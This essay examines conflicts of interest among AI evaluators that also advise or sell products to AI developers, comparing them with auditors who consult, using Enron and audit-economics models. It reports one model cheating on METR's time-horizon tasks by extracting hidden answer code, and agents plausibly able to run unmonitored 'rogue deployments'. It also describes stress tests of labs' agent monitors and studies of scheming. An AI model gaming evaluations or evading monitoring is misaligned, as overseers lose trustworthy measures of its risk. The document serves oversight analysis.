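# Conflicts of interest when AI evaluators also sell services to AI developers

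## AI evaluation, auditing and the meaning of independence

A conflict of interest exists when a person whose judgment others rely on stands to gain from judging one way rather than another. In AI, the issue has come up with evaluators, which are outside organizations that test an AI company's models for danger or review its safety claims. Some evaluators also sell the company advice, tools, data or research (advisory services, for short). The same arrangement is much older in accounting, where firms have often sold tax and consulting work to the companies they audit. Accounting researchers have spent decades studying whether this makes the audits worse.

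### What an AI evaluator does

The developers, or labs, that build the most capable ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test those models themselves. They have the models, the training records and the staff, so in one sense nobody is better placed to do it. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, acknowledges this advantage but considers self-assessment unlikely to be enough, since a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would. Publishing everything would not solve the problem either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It proposes giving outside experts secure access to private information and having them publish conclusions that everybody else can use.

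Evaluators mostly test models and criticize what developers write about risk. For example, before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to the model and its raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working toward an answer. METR used a set of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, and on one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable, so it relied on other evidence, some of it from OpenAI, to conclude that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible.

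One scoring decision changed the result more than twentyfold. Much of evaluation depends on judgments like this, and if an evaluator had a reason to please the developer, these judgments are probably where bias would enter.

Reviewing a risk report is somewhat like refereeing a paper. In February 2026 Anthropic published an argument that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material, and accepted the conclusion but not the case for it. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people inside Anthropic used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but that later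 evidence, including its own tests, had persuaded it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report Anthropic issued in August, again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR accepts no compensation for any of this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though labs give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Other evaluators charge for evaluations, and some also sell other services.

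### What a financial auditor does

A financial auditor checks the accounts prepared by a company's managers. The auditor's staff sample transactions, confirm balances with banks, test the company's internal controls and argue with management over estimates, such as how much of what customers owe will be paid. The auditor then signs an opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture in all material respects, where "material" means big enough to matter to an investor's decision. Audit quality is usually defined as the chance that the auditor both finds a material problem and reports it. An auditor needs skill and access to find the problem, and needs independence to report it because the client would often prefer silence.

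The client also pays for the audit. This arrangement, called auditee-pays, has lasted for several reasons, although it looks like a bad idea. A large listed company has so many shareholders that no single one finds it worthwhile to hire an auditor, and each would gladly use an audit that someone else had bought. When the company pays, they all share the cost in proportion to their holdings. Managers have a reason to agree because investors and banks charge more for capital when they cannot trust the accounts.

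The usual reason given for trusting an audit is that the audit firm has many clients, and its signature is useful to them only as long as investors trust it. A firm that signs false accounts for one client risks losing its income from the others. Investors can also sue it, and regulators can bar it from practice. People who rely on audits assume that these possible losses outweigh whatever the firm could gain by pleasing a single client.

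Non-audit services are tax advice, consulting, computer systems and any other work that an audit firm sells to a client it audits. Non-audit fees add to the firm's economic dependence on the client, meaning the future income it would lose if the client left. The firm may also have to check its own work. But consultants learn things about a client that auditors can use, so a firm that does both might find more problems than a firm that only audits.

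### Independence in fact, in appearance, and under threat

Accountants use "independence" in two senses. Independence in fact means that the auditor is free from bias and reaches whatever conclusion the evidence supports. Independence in appearance means that an informed outsider who knew the auditor's ties to the client would believe the auditor was unbiased. An auditor can have either without the other, because a large consulting contract does not always cause bias, and an auditor with no visible ties may still be afraid to report unwelcome findings. Outsiders cannot observe an auditor's state of mind, so the rules mostly deal with things they can check, such as shareholdings, fees and family connections.

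AI developers have begun to write down similar tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that a METR team would get employee-like access to the company, sets the standard that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Equity and fees are fairly easy to verify. Operational dependence is harder to assess, since an evaluator working inside a lab can stay only while the lab allows it. This need for a developer's continued permission to see unreleased models and private information is access dependence, and an evaluator can have it without being paid.

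The accountants' scheme is more worked out. IESBA, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, publishes an international code of ethics with separate independence standards for audits. The professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, ICAEW, has a code that follows the same method. An accountant has to identify threats to independence, evaluate them and deal with any that are above an acceptable level, for instance by applying a safeguard that brings the threat down. A threat in this sense is no accusation. It is a circumstance that could bend someone's judgment, and accountants sort such circumstances into five types:

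- Self-interest: a financial or other interest could sway the checker. An evaluator that earns a third of its income from one lab has to decide whether to publish a finding that might lose it the contract.
- Self-review: the checker has to judge work that it did or advised on. An evaluator designs a lab's staff survey for a fee, then reviews the risk report that relies on the survey.
- Advocacy: the checker promotes the client's position so far that its objectivity suffers. An evaluator lobbies beside a lab against a safety bill, then assesses the claims that the lab made to lawmakers.
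- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the checker too sympathetic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works out of a research center which also hosts some lab staff.
- Intimidation: pressure, real or perceived, deters the checker from acting objectively. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR, though it redacted nothing and they changed no conclusions.

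Selling advice bears most directly on self-interest and self-review, and months of joint work presumably breed familiarity as well. But the two real cases in the list involve an evaluator that takes no money from labs for its evaluations, and a ban on advisory services would not resolve the problems in either. Nor would it resolve a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

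### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, comes up in nearly every argument about auditors who consult. It was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it declared bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five biggest accounting firms in the world and also did internal auditing and a great deal of consulting for Enron, which called the package "an integrated audit". According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Andersen's fees from Enron in 2000 were about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, a total of about $1 million a week.

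Enron kept liabilities off its books. The board let the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up and run private investment funds, the LJM partnerships, that did business with Enron. In a set of deals called the Raptors, Enron claimed to have hedged its investments against losses, but the hedges were backed by Enron's own stock. Andersen was involved in designing the deals. It billed $5.7 million, on top of its audit fees, for advice on the LJM funds and a related partnership, and then audited the results. In 2001 Andersen decided that the accounting method it had advocated for the Raptors broke the rules, and the correction reduced shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

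The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Andersen's staff voiced many misgivings about Enron internally but never took them to Enron's board. Andersen kept Enron as a client after a February 2001 meeting at which, Fox News (2015) reported, the firm estimated that fees could reach $100 million a year and that it could manage the risks. In March, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his oversight role on the account because Enron wanted him off it.

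Robert Jaedicke, who had chaired Enron's audit committee for more than ten years, still defended the combination afterwards, saying that Enron gained from having Andersen there day to day to help design complex deals from the start. Michael Sutton, a former chief accountant of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the subcommittee it was a "terrible idea". The senators agreed with Sutton and recommended banning companies' outside auditors from consulting for them. Later that month Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted what auditors may sell to the companies they audit. By then a jury had convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm was finished. Little of it remained when the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005. The charge concerned the shredding of Enron documents, so the trial did not establish why the audits had failed.

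The consulting money may have corrupted Andersen's audit of Enron, but the case cannot show that it did. The $25 million audit fee was reason enough to keep Enron happy, and Andersen would have stood to lose it even without a consulting contract. When a senator asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to come in and admit to being too close to management, he said no, such auditors "would not last very long". That is a general problem with having the auditee pay the auditor. Enron's $52 million in fees was also only about half of one percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $10 billion a year, which seems too little to risk the whole firm for, though it presumably mattered more to the partners who ran the account.

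Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001) covers testimony in which Andersen's head of global auditing admitted to "honest errors" and to a professional judgment about one partnership that had turned out to be wrong. Andersen could be expected to offer this explanation, but auditors do get hard questions wrong without being corrupt.

The subcommittee mainly blamed Enron's board, which had approved Fastow's funds despite the obvious conflict of interest and knowingly allowed high-risk accounting. According to the Levin Center, which studies congressional oversight, other committees of Congress found lax accounting standards, weak regulation by the SEC and poor self-governance by the auditing profession. Because so many things went wrong at once, nobody can say how the audit would have gone if Andersen had sold Enron no other services.

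The deeper problem with the Enron example is that Enron is famous because it collapsed. Many large companies bought consulting from their auditors in 2000 and did not collapse, and one disaster chosen after the fact reveals very little about how often the arrangement leads to one. To learn that, researchers have to compare many audits of companies that bought different amounts of consulting from their auditors, or run experiments in which they control the conflict of interest. Accounting has many studies of both kinds, but AI evaluation has almost none so far. The question to ask of the accounting evidence is whether selling advisory services to a developer makes an evaluation of that developer less trustworthy and, if so, what would help.

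## How AI evaluators earn their money

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The four get their money in different ways. METR and Transluce are nonprofits. Apollo Research has venture investors, asks developers to pay for evaluations, and has a product that monitors AI agents. Goodfire is a startup that builds tools for looking inside models, and its investors include Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI.

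A developer may pay for the evaluation itself, an auditee-pays arrangement also used in accounting. It may also buy advisory services from the evaluator or give it free use of a model, which is worth money. An evaluator's staff may own shares in a developer, have worked there, or hope to work there. Evaluators publish a fair amount about which of these ties they have, but very little about how much money is involved.

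### METR takes no money from developers

METR is funded mainly by donations. It lists among its supporters the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise a regulator, the European AI Office, on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

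METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it turns down donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It was previously open to gifts from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

METR says that independent funding lets it pursue the research it finds most promising and helps keep that research accurate. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is probably the best example. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, but it seems unlikely that any of them would have paid for such a study. METR also had more editorial independence than in earlier projects of this kind. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running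 without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

Refusing fees can make hiring harder. METR competes for researchers with labs that pay extremely well, and it has said that fundraising limits its hiring. Donors can also have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the field, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up supposedly independent evaluators, and asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement involving BP and Shell. This tie seems weaker than a fee, because a donor with shares in a lab is not the lab itself, and METR has many donors. But METR's list of supporters doesn't include amounts, so readers can't tell how much it depends on any one donor.

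AI developers also give METR free tokens, the units of text in which they meter and bill the use of their models. METR describes the amount as significant and uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Free use during an evaluation is hard to object to, since an unreleased model is not for sale anyway. But using the tokens for METR's own engineering is closer to a subsidy, because METR would otherwise have to buy them. METR does not put a value on the tokens, but it runs agents on software projects lasting weeks, so they could be worth a considerable amount.

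METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. Its test, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, is to write down the full details of any potential conflict, imagine publishing them, and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is almost word for word the accountants' standard of independence in appearance. However, METR itself has to guess what the reasonable outsider would think, which weakens the test.

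METR takes no fees, but it still advises developers. It developed an early version of the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. In 2025 it recommended changes to OpenAI's safety experiments on the gpt-oss models. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, a project that METR says an Anthropic employee initiated. All of this presumably helped the developers, and METR now assesses companies whose safety practices it has helped to shape, which accountants would call a self-review threat.

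### Apollo Research charges for evaluations

Apollo Research, which has offices in London and San Francisco, is best known for testing whether models scheme, that is, secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It takes the opposite view of payment. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the organization argues that evaluation should model itself on larger, well-established industries and that evaluators deserve fair pay. It therefore generally asks whoever it works for to pay fair market value, at least until the field has matured enough for other arrangements to look promising. It has published four rules on conflicts of interest:

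- Apollo accepts no work for which the pay depends on the outcome.
- Outside its evaluation contracts, Apollo accepts no grants or investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Anyone with a financial interest in an organization stays out of Apollo's evaluation of it.
- Apollo accepts no work that would misrepresent its research or results.

The rule against outcome-based pay removes the most direct incentive, but Apollo could still depend financially on one developer, because the four rules do not limit how much of its income may come from a single source. They forbid Apollo from accepting a developer's grants and investments, but not from selling it a product. Apollo describes the rules as only some of the details of an internal policy, so the full policy may go further.

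In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Until then it had operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a project. Apollo said that demand for its evaluations and research was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. The venture firm 50Y led its seed round, the first substantial investment in a startup, and the company bought its intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer. Philanthropists still pay for part of its governance work and research.

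Apollo also reserved two seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. The board had three seats at the time, and the second mission seat will exist only once the board has six. Mission directors would hold a third of the seats at either size, so the other directors could overrule them in an ordinary majority vote. Apollo said it was still working on further governance mechanisms.

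The product, Watcher, lets a company monitor its AI coding agents, block unwanted actions as they happen and study past failures. In January Apollo promised a separate product team. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a monitoring team with a research half and a product half that "feed into each other", and another team that studies scheming and runs the evaluations. Apollo described no barrier between the monitoring and evaluation teams. It also said in January that it would first seek customers among companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. These could easily include developers whose models it tests, although neither announcement names such a customer.

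Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six Apollo staff are to spend four months inside OpenAI. They will study, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning. Apollo had earlier worked with OpenAI to stress-test the training that OpenAI designed to prevent scheming. Because Apollo tested this training but did not design it, the self-review problem here seems mild. It would be more serious if OpenAI bought Apollo's monitors and then asked Apollo to judge how well OpenAI monitored its agents. To its credit, Apollo got OpenAI to agree that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

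### The argument for selling safety products

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn (2026), writing in a personal capacity, makes the general case for what Apollo is doing. He is concerned with AI that could run a research project that would take a human expert six months or more. He uses "safety product" to mean one that makes such AI meaningfully safer and also makes a profit. His examples include software for running evaluations, monitors for AI agents, and automated red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find out how it fails).

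The argument for selling monitoring products depends on whether lessons from current customers apply to the dangers of future AI systems. Hobbhahn expects powerful future systems to be scaled-up versions of current ones, so a good monitor would need adapting rather than replacing. He also thinks some commercial problems overlap with the more dangerous ones. A bank that wants to stop an AI agent from leaking its data needs a reliable monitor, as does an AI developer worried about scheming. Selling to the bank would give the monitor's makers far more real failures to learn from than they would see in a laboratory. Hobbhahn accepts that if the lessons do not carry over, such products are "an actively bad idea", because customers would distract the makers from the work that matters.

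His second argument is about money. Safety research that AI systems largely carry out themselves would use a lot of computing power, and he expected that an organization could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on it in 2026 or 2027. He guesses that venture capital moves faster than philanthropy. METR's $71 million in commitments is some evidence against this, since Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, announced only slightly more ($80 million) from a round led by venture firms. But METR is probably the best-known nonprofit in the field, and a smaller one could not count on raising as much.

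Hobbhahn argues that people who are only after profit would build safety products too late, because customers ask for protection against failures that have already happened, while a catastrophe has to be prevented before it first happens. He would rather have people who worry about extreme risks build the big safety companies, because he expects companies and governments to have more influence than nonprofits, as they have had in most fields.

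Hobbhahn warns that a company might start by selling safety evaluations to labs, then find that the labs also want capability tests and environments for training their models, which pay better. The company can nearly always argue that the profitable choice will help safety in the long run, which makes it hard to notice when it has drifted. One commenter replied that good founders do change direction and can return to safety later with more capital and a larger team, but this is very close to the drift that Hobbhahn fears.

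His essay is about what a safety company will choose to work on, not whether the company can fairly judge a developer that buys its products.

### Irregular tests models and designs defenses

Irregular, an Israeli AI and computer security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how useful a model would be to someone planning a cyberattack and how well the model withstands attacks. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* announced $80 million in funding, led by the venture firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and annual revenue in the millions of dollars. OpenAI cites Irregular's evaluations in the system cards (the safety documents that developers publish with new models) for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5.

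Irregular also says that it is "designing and building" important defenses for the field. With Anthropic, it wrote a white paper on confidential inference, which protects both the data and the model while the model is running. Researchers at Google DeepMind have used its testing platform. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had hired Irregular to stress-test their models for misuse and recommend ways to prevent it. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, describes testing models and building defenses as parts of one job. Kovacs, in *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*, quotes him as saying that the company builds tools to test advanced systems well before release and also wants to create the mitigations.

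In computer security, people paid to break into a system are usually expected to say how to fix it, and a client that might lose its secrets to a real attacker has good reason to want an honest answer. An AI developer has less reason to want one when the finding is that the model itself would be dangerous in other people's hands, because the developer may have to delay a release while most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

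Irregular's announcement doesn't mention a conflict-of-interest policy or how much of the company's revenue comes from the labs. Very few companies build frontier models, so if they supply most of Irregular's income, losing any one of them would seriously hurt its business. Sales to governments or ordinary businesses would reduce that dependence, and Irregular names the UK government as a partner.

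### Other evaluators

Goodfire and Transluce both have products as well as assessment work. Goodfire's tools are for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Transluce offers Docent, software for analyzing how AI agents behave. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff will review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations on site. Transluce is a nonprofit, so although it has a product, it has no shareholders who want it to maximize sales.

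Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, and that Goodfire is now assessing Anthropic's competitor. This investment could bias Goodfire toward harshness rather than leniency. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Bak-Coleman does not claim that it does.

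In 2026, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's monitoring system. METR reported that they found several new vulnerabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, mainly builds benchmarks. OpenAI funded one of them, FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Paying for a test is different from paying for a favorable review, but a developer has an interest in how its own models look on a benchmark.

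Data vendors have a similar problem on a larger scale. Scale AI sells developers human-written examples for training models, and it also publishes leaderboards that rank models, including those of its potential customers. Even if a vendor's experts aren't trying to please anyone, they might prefer answers in the style they have taught a model to write.

Large professional firms are now entering the market. Anthropic has taken on the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, alongside SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, also evaluates AI systems for clients. Firms of this size should depend much less on any one AI developer than a small evaluator does. But they also have many more services to sell, and size doesn't guarantee independence. Enron's auditor, the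 sister firm of Accenture (called Andersen Consulting until 2001), was also large.

### Job moves, family ties and access

Developers can offer evaluators jobs as well as money, and Bak-Coleman lists several people who have moved between developers and evaluators. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. During METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to a standard checklist question about whether any evaluator was also working for the developer. That answer was correct, since talks are not employment, and Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosure. He mainly objects that the question leaves out recent and future jobs.

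Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. Former lab employees surely have the skills, but drawing evaluators from such a small community also means that shared friends and former employers will be hard to avoid, whoever pays for the evaluations.

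Developers also decide how much access to give. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four organizations good choices but agrees that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. He also observes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this, so even METR depends on OpenAI for access.

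The table below sets the organizations against their ties. A dash leaves the question open, and does not mean that the tie is absent.

| Organization | Developers' payments for evaluation | Advice or joint research | Products | Access | Staff and ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Recommendations and stress tests, without pay | None for sale; free evaluation software | Free tokens, value undisclosed | Hires from OpenAI and Anthropic; one evaluator in job talks with Anthropic |
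| Apollo Research | Asks for market value; amounts undisclosed | Joint research with OpenAI; payment undisclosed | Agent monitoring; developer customers undisclosed | Four months inside OpenAI | Venture investors; size of seed round undisclosed |
| Irregular | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are customers; amounts undisclosed | Recommends fixes; white paper with Anthropic | Testing platform and defensive tools | – | Venture investors |
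| Goodfire | – | – | Interpretability tools | Pilot inside OpenAI | Anthropic invested in 2025; current stake undisclosed |
| Transluce | – | – | Docent | Six weeks inside OpenAI | Co-author of a GPT-4o evaluation had consulted for OpenAI |
| Redwood Research | – | Stress test at OpenAI with METR | – | Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system | – |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI funded FrontierMath | – | – | – | – |
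| Scale AI | – | – | Training data | – | – |

Since 2001, US rules have required listed companies to publish what they pay their auditors for the audit and for other services. Most research on whether consulting makes audits worse uses these figures, which cover thousands of companies. Apollo and Irregular disclose that developers pay them, but neither gives an equivalent breakdown in the announcements described here, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether either earns more from evaluating developers or from selling them other things.

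## Why selling advice could weaken or improve an evaluation

In the early 1980s, economists worked out how consulting might affect an audit, before the 2001 disclosure rule gave them good figures to test their ideas. They assumed that an auditor weighs what it could gain by keeping a client happy against what it could lose by getting caught. Psychologists later objected that most auditors who go wrong sincerely believe their own biased judgments, so they aren't weighing gains against losses.

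### Finding a problem and reporting it

The usual definition of audit quality comes from DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*. It multiplies two chances:

audit quality = (chance of finding a problem) × (chance of reporting it once found)

An auditor who finds everything and reports nothing scores zero, and so does a perfectly honest auditor who never finds anything.

In another paper of the same year, DeAngelo explained why an auditor might not report what it finds. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out the argument. An auditor has to learn how a new client's business works, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Firms bidding for the job know this, and competition drives the first year's fee below cost, a practice called low-balling. The winner recovers its loss in later years by charging more than the work costs,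 but it earns this later profit, called a quasi-rent, only if the client stays. A client that threatens to leave therefore has some power over its auditor, even if it buys only audits.

Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors have a significant learning curve. The objection doesn't seem fatal, because any profitable work that would end if the client left, such as consulting, gives the auditor the same reason to avoid offending the client.

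*Auditing, Consulting, and Auditor Independence* (Simunic, 1984) suggested that a firm that audits and consults for the same client may benefit from knowledge spillovers, where what it learns in one job helps with the other. For example, an evaluator that had spent three months helping a lab build monitors for its AI agents would know which logs to ask for and which kinds of misbehavior the monitors tend to miss.

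However, knowledge can also flow from the audit to the consulting. The firm then earns more from consulting and the client becomes more valuable to keep, but the audit is no better. This may be why *The Effects of Restricting Nonaudit Services on Audit Quality and Audit Value* (Chan and Liu) cites Simunic's paper both for the benefits of combining the two services and for the economic bonds that weaken independence.

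Knowledge gained from advisory work may not reach the evaluators who could use it. *The Revival of Large Consulting Practices at the Big 4 and Audit Quality* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) considers what happens when an audit firm buys a consulting practice. Experts in data analytics, for instance, might help audit teams in the same office. But the partners and directors interviewed for the study said that consultants generally have little incentive to help auditors. An AI evaluator could easily have the same problem if its advisory staff had their own customers and deadlines. And if it separated its advisory and evaluation teams to prevent bias, it would also lose much of the knowledge they might have shared.

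The overall effect could go either way. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an evaluator without advisory work finds half of the serious problems in a developer's models and reports 90% of those it finds. Its quality is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. With advisory work, it finds 70% of the problems but reports only 60% of those, because it has become reluctant to upset the developer. Its quality is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the public hears about slightly fewer problems even though the evaluator is much better at finding them. Selling advice would improve the evaluation if the evaluator reported more than about 64% of what it found (0.45 ÷ 0.7).

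Nobody has measured these chances for an AI evaluator, and fairly small changes in them reverse the answer, so two people could agree on the theory and still disagree about whether to allow advisory services.

DeAngelo's definition also leaves out the safety benefit of problems that are fixed but never reported. Out of 100 serious problems, the evaluator that sells advice finds 70 and reports 42, leaving 28 unreported. Without advisory work, it would find 50 and report 45, leaving five unreported. If the developer quietly fixes most of the 28, its models may be safer even though the public knows less about them. This is an argument for advisory work, but not a strong argument for having the same organization publish the evaluation, since the developer could buy the advice from somebody else.

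### When keeping quiet pays

The chance of reporting depends on what the evaluator stands to lose either way. An evaluator that cared only about money would report bad news if

(chance of losing the client) × (future profit from the client) < (chance of exposure) × (cost of exposure)

The left side is the expected cost of reporting. The right side is the expected cost of keeping quiet.

In an invented example, an evaluator expects to make a profit of $0.5 million a year from evaluating one developer for five years, or $2.5 million in total (ignoring interest). If it reports a serious problem, there is a 30% chance that the developer will drop the evaluator, so reporting has an expected cost of $0.75 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that someone will find out, which would cost it $20 million. Keeping quiet therefore has a higher expected cost, $2 million, so the evaluator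 reports the problem.

Now suppose the evaluator also sells the developer advice, at a profit of $1.5 million a year. The client is now worth $10 million over five years, so a 30% chance of losing it means an expected loss of $3 million. This is more than $2 million, so the evaluator keeps quiet. It would do the same for any advisory profit above about $0.83 million a year.

The arithmetic would be the same if the extra money came from a larger evaluation contract, but advice is a particular worry because it can outgrow the original business. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite figures showing that by 1999 non-audit services brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenues and 70% of their profits.

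In DeAngelo's model, the $20 million would be mainly future profit from other clients, which would leave an auditor that investors no longer trusted. She called this a "collateral bond" against cheating. In the example, it could come from eight other developers worth $2.5 million each. If there were only three, the bond would be $7.5 million and a 10% chance of losing it would cost $0.75 million, so the evaluator would have no financial reason to report even before it sold any advice. DeAngelo concluded that audit firms with many clients should be more independent.

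In this model, advisory work need not do harm if every client buys the same amount. If all nine developers bought the advice, the other eight would be worth $80 million to the evaluator, and the expected cost of keeping quiet would rise to $8 million, well above the $3 million at stake. The danger comes from one client that buys much more than the others. But an AI evaluator may not have nine paying developers, since few companies build frontier models.

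Reputation deters an evaluator from misconduct only if outsiders can eventually discover what it did. Dopuch and Simunic, as described by Simunic and Stein, argued that an auditor's credibility has to rest on something outsiders can observe, such as its name, because they never see the details of the examination. An evaluator with a good name could probably suppress several findings before its reputation suffered.

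Lawsuits can make a firm pay damages if it is exposed. They can also make exposure more likely, because courts can force a firm to hand over documents. In 1995 Congress weakened this deterrent. Under joint and several liability, investors could recover their entire loss from the auditor. Congress replaced this with proportionate liability, which generally limits what the auditor owes to its share of the blame. Moore and colleagues note that the accounting industry generously supported the change.

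Having many clients may protect a firm better than it protects the people who do the work. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, examined the Big Five, then the largest accounting firms. No client accounted for as much as 0.2% of the total sales of the US companies that its firm audited. But the average client accounted for about 8% of the total sales of the companies audited by its local office. Losing a large client could mean job cuts in that office and lower pay for its partners.

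Mistakes in auditing a large client are also more dangerous for the auditor. Reynolds and Francis calculated that if General Motors' shares fell by 10%, a lawsuit for the loss would exceed the annual worldwide revenue of any Big Five firm. They found that audit offices were stricter with their larger clients, which suggests that fear of exposure outweighed dependence. But they measured the clients' size and not their spending on consulting, so this is only indirect evidence about advisory services. Francis, who held a professorship named after the audit firm KPMG, sent the paper to the SEC in 2000, when the agency was proposing to restrict consulting by auditors.

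### A ban could make auditors work less

The calculation above assumes the evaluator has already found the problem. In Chan and Liu's model, the auditor also decides how hard to look for problems.

In their model, an auditor receives a flat fee for checking whether a company is good or bad. The harder it works, the likelier it is to find evidence that a bad company is bad. Hard work also teaches it things about the company that it can later sell as consulting. If the auditor gives a clean opinion, investors put money in. A bad company then has a probability p of succeeding anyway, in which case the auditor earns its consulting profit. Otherwise the company fails and the auditor has to pay damages, L. An auditor that has found bad evidence will therefore hide it if

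p × (consulting profit) > (1 − p) × L

For example, if p is one half, the auditor hides the evidence whenever the consulting profit is larger than the damages.

A regulator can make the auditor honest by capping consulting at the point where the two sides are equal. But the cap also gives the auditor less reason to learn about the company, so the auditor puts less effort into the audit and finds fewer problems. If damages are high, a loose cap is enough to keep the auditor honest and little effort is lost, but if damages are low, the cap has to be tight. Chan and Liu prove that the cap makes audit quality worse when damages are below a certain level and better when they are above it.

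This result is surprising because a restriction on consulting would seem most useful where lawsuits are weak. In the model, a cap on consulting is also better than a complete ban, because more consulting simply makes the auditor work harder as long as it reports honestly.

I would not carry this over to AI evaluators without changes, as the result depends heavily on why the auditor works at all.

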